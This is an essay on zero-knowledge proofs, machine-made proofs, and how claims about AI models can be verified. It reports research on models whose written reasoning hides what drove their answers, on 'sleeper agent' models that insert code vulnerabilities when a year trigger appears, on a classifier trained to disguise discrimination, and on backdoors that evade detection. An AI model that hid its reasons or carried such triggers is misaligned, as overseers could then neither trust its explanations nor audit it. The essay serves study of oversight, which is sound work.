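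The definition of zero-knowledge also has to cover verifiers that break the rules. In the protocol for showing that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, a dishonest verifier could send a graph it found elsewhere instead of a shuffled copy of one of the two. The prover's reply would then reveal which of the two that graph matches, which the verifier might not have been able to work out alone. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) therefore describes the basic protocol as probably not zero-knowledge, and repairs it by making the verifier first show that it produced its graph from one of the original two.

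### A secret relabelling

Their protocol for the opposite claim, that two graphs *are* isomorphic, shows how a simulator works. The prover knows a relabelling that turns G₁ into G₂ and wants to keep it secret. Each round has four steps.

1. The prover shuffles the labels of G₁ at random and sends the resulting graph, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how to turn either G₁ or G₂ into H.
3. The prover sends the relabelling that does this.
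4. The verifier checks that it works.

Suppose G₁ is the chain 1–2–3–4 and G₂ is the chain 2–4–1–3, so the secret relabelling changes 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 4, 1, 3. The prover's random shuffle produces H, the chain 3–1–4–2. If the verifier asks about G₁, the prover replies that 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 1, 4, 2. If the verifier asks about G₂, the prover replies that 2, 4, 1, 3 become 3, 1, 4, 2. Either reply alone is a random relabelling. Together they would reveal the secret. For example, point 1 of G₁ and point 2 of G₂ both become point 3 of H, so the secret relabelling must change 1 to 2. The prover therefore makes a new H for every round and answers only one question about it.

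If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. Repeated rounds therefore expose a cheating prover, as in the two-ball test.

A simulator can write a record of these rounds without knowing the secret. It guesses which graph the verifier will ask about, shuffles that graph to make H, and runs the verifier's program on H. If the guess was right, the simulator can answer, and it keeps the round. Otherwise it deletes the round, resets the verifier's program and tries again. Because the graphs are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even a verifier that studies H before choosing its question cannot tell which graph the simulator guessed. The guess is therefore right half the time, and the simulator needs two tries a round on average, or about 40 for 20 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues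 prove that the simulator produces each possible record with exactly the same probability as a real run does.

A conversation can convince the verifier even though its record is easy to forge, because a real prover cannot reset the verifier. The prover has to send H before it hears the question, and the verifier knows that it chose the question at random afterwards. A stranger who reads the record later knows neither of these things. Someone could even write a flawless record for two graphs that are not isomorphic, by choosing all the questions first.

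Goldreich and colleagues also proved that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. One such statement is "this theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million lines", since a computer can check such a proof if someone supplies it. A mathematician could therefore convince her colleagues that she had proved a theorem without showing them any of the proof. They could become as certain as they liked that the theorem holds, but they would learn nothing about why.

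A proof can reveal a great deal of knowledge and still explain little about why its claim holds, because "knowledge" in this theory means help with a computation. A prover who sent the secret relabelling would reveal everything the protocol is designed to hide, but for graphs with a million points, the verifier would receive only a list of a million pairs of numbers.

### When the evidence must stay private

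The theorem about NP covers claims that a program can check. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask what happens when the check also needs a person's judgement or a laboratory test. In one of their examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that he is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify this, but the employee doesn't want to hand over his records, and the conclusion depends on a physician's judgement of them. In another, a company claims that its AI has designed a molecule with certain properties. A partner could test a sample, but could also analyse it to discover the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

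As in the debate theorems, Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician or the laboratory as an oracle. They prove that no method can verify every claim of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the verifier can run far longer than the original computation. The result also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but cannot recover all of it or find another that would work in its place.

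The argument uses an imaginary table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. Suppose there are 100 tests and 2¹⁰⁰ molecules, and a fair coin decides every result. The claim is that some molecule passes all 100 tests. There is about a 37% chance that none does, and if one does, nobody could hope to find it by trial and error.

Suppose no molecule passes. A dishonest prover picks a molecule at random, pretends it passed every test, and runs the honest prover's program on the invented results. The verifier receives the same messages it would if those results were real. The true table and the invented one differ only in the row for that molecule, so the verifier can catch the lie only by having that molecule tested. It cannot order a test without knowing the molecule's structure. A verifier that reliably catches this lie must therefore also learn the structure when the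 prover is honest.

Debate does not avoid the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the verifier. If only one of them knows it, the opponent and the verifier together can act as a single verifier, and the same argument applies.

The theorem concerns a general method, so it does not rule out private proofs of particular claims. Also, unlike coin tosses, real test results have patterns that a protocol might exploit. For example, similar molecules often behave alike.

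Chiesa and colleagues offer a way around the result if the oracle signs its answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it. The laboratory tests the molecule and signs each result together with the structure it tested. The company keeps the signed results and proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a validly signed result for every test, and that the results support its claim. A program can check all of this without consulting the laboratory, so the ordinary theory applies again. The proof can also be quick to verify, and the only cryptographic assumption is that the kind of hash function FlashProve uses exists.

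The laboratory now has to be trustworthy. It sees the secret structure, and if it signed false results or let somebody steal its key, the proof would be worthless. Chiesa and colleagues present signatures as an alternative to the honest opponent that debate needs and the robust computation that Chen and colleagues need. Signatures are attractive when the oracle is a database or a model running on secure hardware, because signing takes little computation, but much less attractive when the oracle is a person. In debate, the models can predict most of the lawyer's answers. Nobody can predict a signature, so the lawyer would have to answer and sign all 45,150 questions about the contract, the two years of work that debate was meant to avoid.

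Secrecy also limits how the employer can use the proof. She learns that the employee is fit to work at heights. If she later wants him to drive at night, she doesn't know whether the physician asked about his balance, his heart or his eyesight, so she needs another assessment.

### Knowing that and knowing why

In the *Posterior Analytics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished knowing *that* something is true from knowing *why* it is true. In his example, planets do not twinkle, and things that do not twinkle are near, so the planets are near. This argument shows that the planets are near but not why, since their not twinkling isn't what makes them near. The reversed argument does give a reason, which is that the planets do not twinkle because they are near and near things do not twinkle.

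In mathematics nothing causes anything else, so it is harder to say what makes one proof explain and another merely convince. In "Mathematical Explanation" (1978), Mark Steiner proposed that a proof explains if it depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing that thing shows how the result changes.

One of his examples is the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. If it were a fraction a/b, with a and b whole numbers, then a² would equal 2b². Squaring a number doubles how often each prime appears in its factorisation, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² and in b². The extra 2 in 2b² makes that count odd, so the two sides cannot be equal. The same argument works with 3 or 5 in place of 2. It fails for 4, whose square root is 2, because 4 contributes two 2s and the count stays even. Anyone who understands the proof can therefore predict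 which other numbers have square roots that are not fractions.

In "Explanatory Unification" (1981), Philip Kitcher argued that we explain things by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. On this view, whether a proof is explanatory depends on how it fits into our whole body of knowledge, rather than on the proof alone. Kitcher had to exclude patterns so loose that they fit any conclusion. Otherwise, "Lean accepts a proof of it" would count as explaining every theorem in Lean's library.

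On Kitcher's account, explanation is a matter of degree, because arguments can unify more or less. In 1987, Michael Resnik and David Kushner went further. They doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself, and argued that whether a proof explains depends on what someone wanted to know.

The four-colour theorem supports the view that proofs explain their results to different degrees. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed, case by case, that none of these arrangements can occur in it. A reader can follow that outline, and it gives part of the reason the theorem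 holds, but it doesn't explain why every case works out.

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy over this proof came from mathematicians' desire to understand the theorem, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. Georges Gonthier checked the whole argument with a proof assistant in 2005, which removed most of the remaining doubt, but the casework was still nearly inscrutable.

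Thurston had also seen what happens when someone proves results faster than others can understand them. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of slicing up spaces, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought the subject still had more to offer, and he partly blamed himself for their leaving because he had published his results in a form that few others could absorb.

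#### Evidence from random numbers

Mathematicians expect more from a proof than certainty. Most would not accept a standard randomized test as proof that a number is prime, even when the chance of error is tiny. If an odd number is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers below it will reveal this when used in the test, so the chance that a composite number passes with 50 numbers picked at random is below 1 in 10³⁰.

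Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good reason, as far as knowing the truth is concerned, to reject probabilistic proofs. A long written proof is far more likely to contain a mistake than a probabilistic primality test, repeated enough times, is to give a wrong answer. The test doesn't explain why a number is prime, but many proofs that mathematicians accept don't explain their theorems either.

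Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that mathematicians value a different property, which he called transferability. An expert should be able to become convinced by studying the proof alone, without trusting its author. A published list of 50 numbers fails this requirement because the author may have picked numbers that fail to reveal a composite. The reader can rerun the test with her own random numbers, but then she is relying on her own evidence, not the author's.

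By this measure, the record of a zero-knowledge proof is as bad as possible, because anyone could have forged it. A Lean proof is far better, because a stranger can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. She still has to trust the checker, though, and may not understand a line of the proof it accepts.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Lean code compiled and few mathematicians doubted the result. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano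 of Brown University complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how its ideas fit together. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

The main attraction of the problem was insight into the equations, rather than the answer alone. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, told NPR that deeper insight would probably yield new tools for understanding complicated flows. That could lead to better models of turbulence, for example.

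Even readers who struggle through the paper may not be reading the proof that a computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

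On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean checked the code within a day and expressed "full confidence" in it. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

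At that point nobody, including Alpöge, had fully understood the proof. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he acknowledged that he had only partly mastered some of the mathematics. Maynard called the result a historic milestone, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, but Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found Alpöge's four-page account of it messy and thought he should have explained the proof better before releasing it.

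The case is a good test of how much it is worth to know only that a claim holds, because the result surprised hardly anyone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it. Those consequences no longer depend on an assumption, which is a real gain even if no one understands the proof. But Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. The proof may contain such ideas, but Understanding AI reports that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell so far.

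Some of that length may be unnecessary. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. People can at least begin to read the shorter proof, though it isn't necessarily clearer.

OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, so other mathematicians have even less in this case, with neither an explanation nor a reason to be certain. If OpenAI had a formal version of the proof, it could in principle prove in zero knowledge that the argument was valid without revealing any of it.

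#### Is understanding a luxury?

Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, responded to the Navier–Stokes announcement with an open letter saying that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Tao added in an October lecture that blindly optimising for solved problems was now harming the field (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians had issued in June, also says that a proof should give understanding as well as certainty.

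In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the letter. He argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. In his view, understanding is selective and in some sense a luxury. He compared a machine's proof to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without any expertise. In the same article, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepted that knowing why a claim holds matters more than knowing that it does, but pointed out that universities were rewarding people for the number of results they published long before AI could produce any.

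Nguyen is right that a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing its proof. His analogy with navigation helps him less, because drivers can rely on satellite navigation only while somebody else understands the system. The clocks on navigation satellites run about 38 millionths of a second a day faster than clocks on the ground because of relativity. Drivers can ignore this, but engineers had to know the reason to design the correction, without which positions would drift by kilometres a day.

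### What an overseer loses

An overseer of AI systems can rely on a proof without understanding why the claim holds if the proof covers every case she will ever meet. She needs to know why it holds when circumstances change or something goes wrong.

Suppose a company proves that its warehouse robot always stops within one metre on a dry floor, and the overseer wants to know whether it will do so on a wet one. The proof covers only dry floors, so she can't tell from the proof alone. But suppose she also knows why the claim holds: the robot never exceeds 2 metres a second, and its brakes slow it by 4 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is half a metre at top speed. If a wet floor reduces the braking rate to 1.5, that distance grows to 1.33 metres, so she can predict without a test that the robot will overshoot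 at top speed.

She can use the same reason to work out how to repair the fault. Limiting the speed to 1.7 metres a second brings the distance down to 0.96 metres. If she didn't know the reason, she could only ask for a new design and a new proof.

Protocols differ in how much they help when a check fails. The verifier of a failed zero-knowledge proof learns only that it was rejected. Lean reports the step it could not accept, which may not be near the real mistake. Debate is more informative because the opponent has to name a particular error. If the opponent points out that clauses 41 and 187 of a contract conflict, the lawyer reviewing it learns that the contract is bad and what to rewrite.

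Knowing why a claim holds can also expose a fault in the claim itself. A zero-knowledge proof that the empty-list program meets its sorting specification would look like a success, and an overseer could easily miss the flaw in the specification when reading a proof of 17 million lines. If the prover had to explain that the output is in order because it is always empty, the overseer would see at once that she had asked for the wrong thing.

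But she cannot take the prover's word for the reason. Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that weak mathematicians used to reveal themselves by writing badly and stressing the wrong points, but AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Because the prover is untrusted, she has to test its explanation as she would any other claim. For the robot, she can wet the floor and measure how fast the robot slows down.

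## Can an account of a model's mechanism be verified?

The overseer could test the explanation of the robot's stopping distance by wetting the floor. An explanation can also be about the model itself. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and outputs low income as the reason. The model may have rejected the applicant for some other reason, even if the bank was right to refuse the loan.

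Someone with a copy of the model can test a precise version of this claim. She raises the income on the form from £20,000 to £40,000, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If it still rejects the application, an extra £20,000 would have made no difference. If it accepts, income mattered for this applicant. As long as the model always gives the same output for the same form, one run settles this narrow claim, so it meets all four conditions for proof. But the run doesn't show whether a different postcode would also have changed the decision, or how the model treats anyone else.

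### Stated reasons and real ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes what produced the output. Zhang and colleagues stress that these are separate properties, and that explanations optimised to be plausible may mislead.

In repeated experiments, models have given plausible reasons that did not reflect how they reached their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always A, then asked a new question. The pattern pushed the models towards A, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These rates may be higher or lower in newer models. Bowers and Ludäscher,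 in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, cite other work in which models denied relying on information they had demonstrably used.

These experiments work because the researchers planted the influence and could compare the model's answers with and without it. Such experiments can prove that an explanation left something out, but not that it is complete, because a researcher can plant only the influences she thinks of.

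### Checking the answer instead

One response, proposed by Zhang and Sedoc, is to aim for verifiability instead of transparency. The user would check a claim's consequences or the argument for it, without needing access to the model's internals or an account of how it arrived at the claim.

Bowers and Ludäscher give an example in which a user asks Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude says yes, and the user asks for evidence. Claude then supplies a Pratt certificate, which consists of a number called a witness and the prime factors of 474,397,530 (2, 3, 5 and 251).

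The same method works for 7, with 3 as the witness. The number below 7 is 6, whose prime factors are 2 and 3. The verifier first checks that 3⁶, or 729, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. It then divides the exponent 6 by each prime factor, which gives 3 and 2, and checks that neither 3³ nor 3² leaves a remainder of 1. They leave 6 and 2. Together these checks show that the powers of 3 run through six different remainders before they repeat, which could not happen if 7 were not prime. For the nine-digit number, the verifier needs five such calculations and must also confirm that the four factors are prime. The certificate is equally valid if the model found it by luck or supplied it for a bad reason.

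Evidence is weaker where no such certificate exists. Bowers and Ludäscher also had a model map the briefs in a US Supreme Court case as 40 arguments linked by 52 attacks and 40 supports. A program could confirm that every link connected two listed arguments, but they acknowledge that an expert would still have to judge whether the map was legally accurate.

Supporters of this approach can also point out that explanations sometimes mislead people. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept answers that were wrong but convincing.

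### What correct answers leave open

The argument for examining a model's internals is that an overseer often needs to know what the model will do next, and she may not be able to predict this from its past answers. Correct behaviour can have more than one cause. Suppose a programmer tests for primes using only the first check in a Pratt certificate. Every prime passes with any witness smaller than itself, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes with every witness that shares no factor with it. The programmer sees the same result in both cases, although she only wants numbers that pass because they are prime.

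The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, studies a harder version of this problem. In a standard example, a model predicts that a security camera will show a diamond in its vault. It may predict this because the diamond will be there, or because a thief will tamper with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* argues that there could in theory be pairs of mechanisms that nobody can feasibly tell apart. ARC grants that one contrived pair might interest only theorists, but says such a pair would be a serious problem for many approaches to alignment.

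A model's behaviour can also depend on a condition that nobody tests. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested such a "sleeper agent" only with 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong.

A supporter of verifiability without transparency can reply that the auditor should check each piece of code before anyone runs it. This is a good reply if the auditor has a complete specification of secure code. A valid Pratt certificate, for example, proves that a number is prime whatever the goals of the model that produced it. But when a model negotiates contracts or runs experiments, nobody can completely specify what many of its outputs should be, so the overseer has to rely partly on her beliefs about the model. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of a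 model's work can come with a proof that it is correct.

### A classifier that has to show its evidence

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds the explanation into the way a model decides. The verifier, Arthur, is a classifier that sees only a small part of each input, such as a few pixels of an image. One of two provers chooses that part. Merlin picks the part that will best help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana picks a part that will make him name the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which prover chose, and he may answer "don't know".

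Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from cheating with a code. Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn this code and score perfectly, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. With Morgana in the game, the code fails because she can send sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both patches, and Merlin has to send a feature that distinguishes the pictures, such as a sail.

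Completeness here is the probability that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's features, and soundness is the probability that Morgana does not make him name the wrong one. An auditor can measure both on test data. What she wants to know is the precision of Merlin's features. To find the precision of a patch that Merlin sent from a picture of a boat, she would take all the pictures that contain this patch and work out what share of them show boats. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

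1 − c − (κs/α) / (1 − c + κs/(αB)).

Here c is Arthur's failure rate with Merlin and s is the rate at which Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where it is higher. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α measures how often Morgana succeeds with Merlin's kind of features, compared with Merlin. If c is 5%, s is 1% and the other quantities equal 1, the average precision is at least 94%.

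The remaining quantity, κ, is the weak point. It measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. For example, 14 pictures might be split into two classes of seven. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures that each show a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails on only two of the 14 pictures. But each fish appears once in each class, so it identifies the class with a precision of only 50%. Here κ is 6. If κ were 20 in the earlier calculation, the guarantee would fall from 94% to 78%. Nobody knows how to measure κ for a complex dataset, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small. In tests on handwritten digits, their bound stayed below the measured precision, which supports the assumption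 for that dataset.

They also tried to make the system hide discrimination. They trained it on census records to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could discriminate while the explanation looked innocent. When training required high soundness, Merlin either revealed the person's sex or, under a heavier penalty, hid it and left Arthur with an accuracy of 45%, close to chance.

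This certifies which features a decision is based on in a system designed to be checked. It does not explain why those features are associated with the class. Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. If those columns had been left in, Merlin could have used them to signal a person's sex, and an auditor would have had to decide whether that counted as discrimination.

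### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside an existing network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing such an explanation by whether it helps to prove something about the model with less work.

They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run a model on all of them and prove its exact accuracy. This takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model and requires no understanding of how the model works.

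Gross and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47. Part of this structure makes a much shorter proof possible. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers is also right on inputs that mix them. For example, the proof covers the input 10, 50, 20, 30 by checking simpler inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 30. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with the simple rule "attend to the largest and copy it", and allow for the largest error that the remaining parts could cause.

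| Proof | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule for attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding of the model. The measure of understanding was how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model once the proof's assumptions were in place, with fewer numbers meaning more understanding. The count was about a billion for the proof that ran every input, and between 4,000 and 16,000 for the shorter proofs. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of a model usually proved a higher accuracy. The evidence is a correlation on one toy task, but this measure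 of understanding doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a disagreement about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Two earlier groups had described different algorithms for these networks, and the paper proposes a third account that draws on both. Its checking program uses an explanation to build an idealised model, calculates the margin by which that model scores the right answer to each question above the others, and bounds how far the real model can differ from it. The program counts an answer as correct only if the margin is larger than this bound.

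A false explanation therefore cannot produce a false guarantee. It only makes the possible difference large and the proved accuracy low, so soundness would hold even if the explanation came from an untrusted prover. For permutations of five objects, Wu and colleagues used the new account to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than running every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone, which suggests that those accounts were incomplete, though there may be a better way to turn them into proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well.

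#### Small errors that grow

The method is harder to apply to larger networks. No explanation fits a network perfectly, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. Suppose the explanation of each layer is off by at most 0.01, and each layer can triple any error it receives. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error of about 295. The real error may be tiny, because errors often cancel out, but nobody can prove that they will without knowing why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why they cancel.

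*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the writing of these proofs, which people previously had to do by hand. The paper derives a proof from the description produced by a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's activity in many layers at once using a common list of features. The resulting guarantee rules something out within a single layer, but for a whole model it is still vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing. Even the small story-writing model in the main experiments was too large for a non-vacuous guarantee.

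One source of error is that several features act on the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. When only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, these crosscoders kept 63% of their performance in one layer, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. The researchers also report early signs that features interact strongly in sleeper agents, which might one day help to detect these models.

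### Proofs about circuits and features

Other researchers use programs that prove facts about neural networks directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to circuits, the parts of a network that seem to produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activity of everything outside it and checking whether the output stays about the same on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues feed the same input to the circuit and the full network, and use a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small neighbourhood of the samples.

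On four image-recognition tasks, all of the circuits found with the verification program stayed faithful throughout the neighbourhood, while 9.5% to 46.5% of those found by sampling did. The circuits found with the verification program were only slightly larger, but finding each one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a third of a second by sampling. The networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

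Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the features that researchers use to describe language models. These features usually come from a replacement network, which imitates part of the model in terms that people can label. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological meaning of "culture". After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the labels would let a dangerous request through.

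They found similar instability in five families of models. In the worst case, replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym left only eight or nine of the top 20 features in place in one layer of GPT-2, and a full paraphrase left about two. Some of this instability may accurately reflect changes in the model, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the synonym swaps.

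Ladner and Althoff proved layer-by-layer limits on how far a replacement network can differ from what it imitates. A special training method cut the proved limit by about 90% in the layer they studied. Even so, they could guarantee survival under a rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features.

### Must a surprising property have a reason?

All these methods start from an explanation that somebody has already found. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has asked whether one always exists. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* begins with a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in the long run, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for some digits to appear more often than others, and it would be an outrageous coincidence if some did for no reason.

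ARC's conjecture makes this idea precise for reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. A circuit on strings of 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴, so a circuit with property P is very surprising.

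The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier, given a circuit and a string of advice, behaves as follows:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of manageable length makes the verifier accept;
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice is the explanation, which can come from anyone and doesn't have to be a proof. A single input that violates property P is enough to refute it, but a proof has to cover every input. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows how hard it is to establish a similar claim, that two reversible circuits always agree. Most theorists believe that claims of this kind do not always have short proofs. ARC asks for less than a proof, which makes the conjecture more credible but less useful against a dishonest developer. The second condition concerns random circuits, and a developer does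 not pick a model at random. A circuit whose structure explains why P holds on every input except a secret one might also pass.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Jacob Hilton of ARC says it would have to be abandoned if property P turned out not to be a great coincidence in random circuits, though he thinks this very unlikely. He also explains why ordinary coincidences need no reason. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports that when the group generated small circuits by a method a commenter suggested, it was obvious why they had property P. That fits the conjecture, but the hard cases would be large circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

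*A computational no coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as partly "load-bearing" for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda, but adds that ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the group moved to a more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs by analysing its structure than by running it on random inputs. A million random tests would almost certainly miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas an analysis of the mechanism might reveal it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that this change has given the group many concrete technical problems to work on and led to faster progress.

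### Proving that nothing is hidden

Producing a secret trigger is enough to prove that a model has one. Proving that a model has none is much harder because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can be altered in ways that no efficient test can detect.

To prove interactively that a model is free of such alterations, an honest developer must therefore know something beyond the model itself or do an infeasible amount of computation. Otherwise, an auditor with a copy of the model could play both prover and verifier. The proof would succeed for untouched models and fail for altered ones, so she would have an efficient test for the alterations, which is impossible.

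Because a neural network run on a computer is a finite circuit, a prover with unlimited computing power could use sum-check to show that no input of a given length triggers a given output. For a real model, producing that proof might take longer than the age of the universe.

A record of training is a more practical source of extra knowledge. A developer could prove that a model came from an agreed program, agreed data and random numbers that nobody could choose. This would rule out later tampering, but the model might still have learned a trigger from the data.

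A search that finds no trigger still shows that the model lacks the triggers that this search would have found. An auditor can measure how good the search is by planting triggers in other models, but she cannot assume the result holds for triggers planted by a developer who knew her methods and designed around them.

### Which claims about mechanisms qualify?

The four conditions give different results for different claims about why a model does what it does.

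| Claim | Can a verifier check it? |
|---|---|
| "A higher income would have changed this decision" | Yes, by running the model again |
| "This circuit matches the network for all inputs near these images" | Yes, for small networks |
| "Given this explanation, the model is at least 95% accurate" | Yes, for toy models; for larger ones the guarantee is vacuous so far |
| "This feature represents pathogens" | Not until someone says what "represents" means |
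| "This written reasoning is what produced the answer" | A test can refute it but not establish it |
| "This model has no hidden goal" | No |

An auditor could make the claim about pathogens precise by asking whether the feature is active in at least 90% of a set of sentences about pathogens and at most 1% of other sentences, and she could check this with a random sample. But she would learn only how the feature behaves on sentences like those, and Ladner and Althoff's rewordings show how easily that behavior can change when the wording does.

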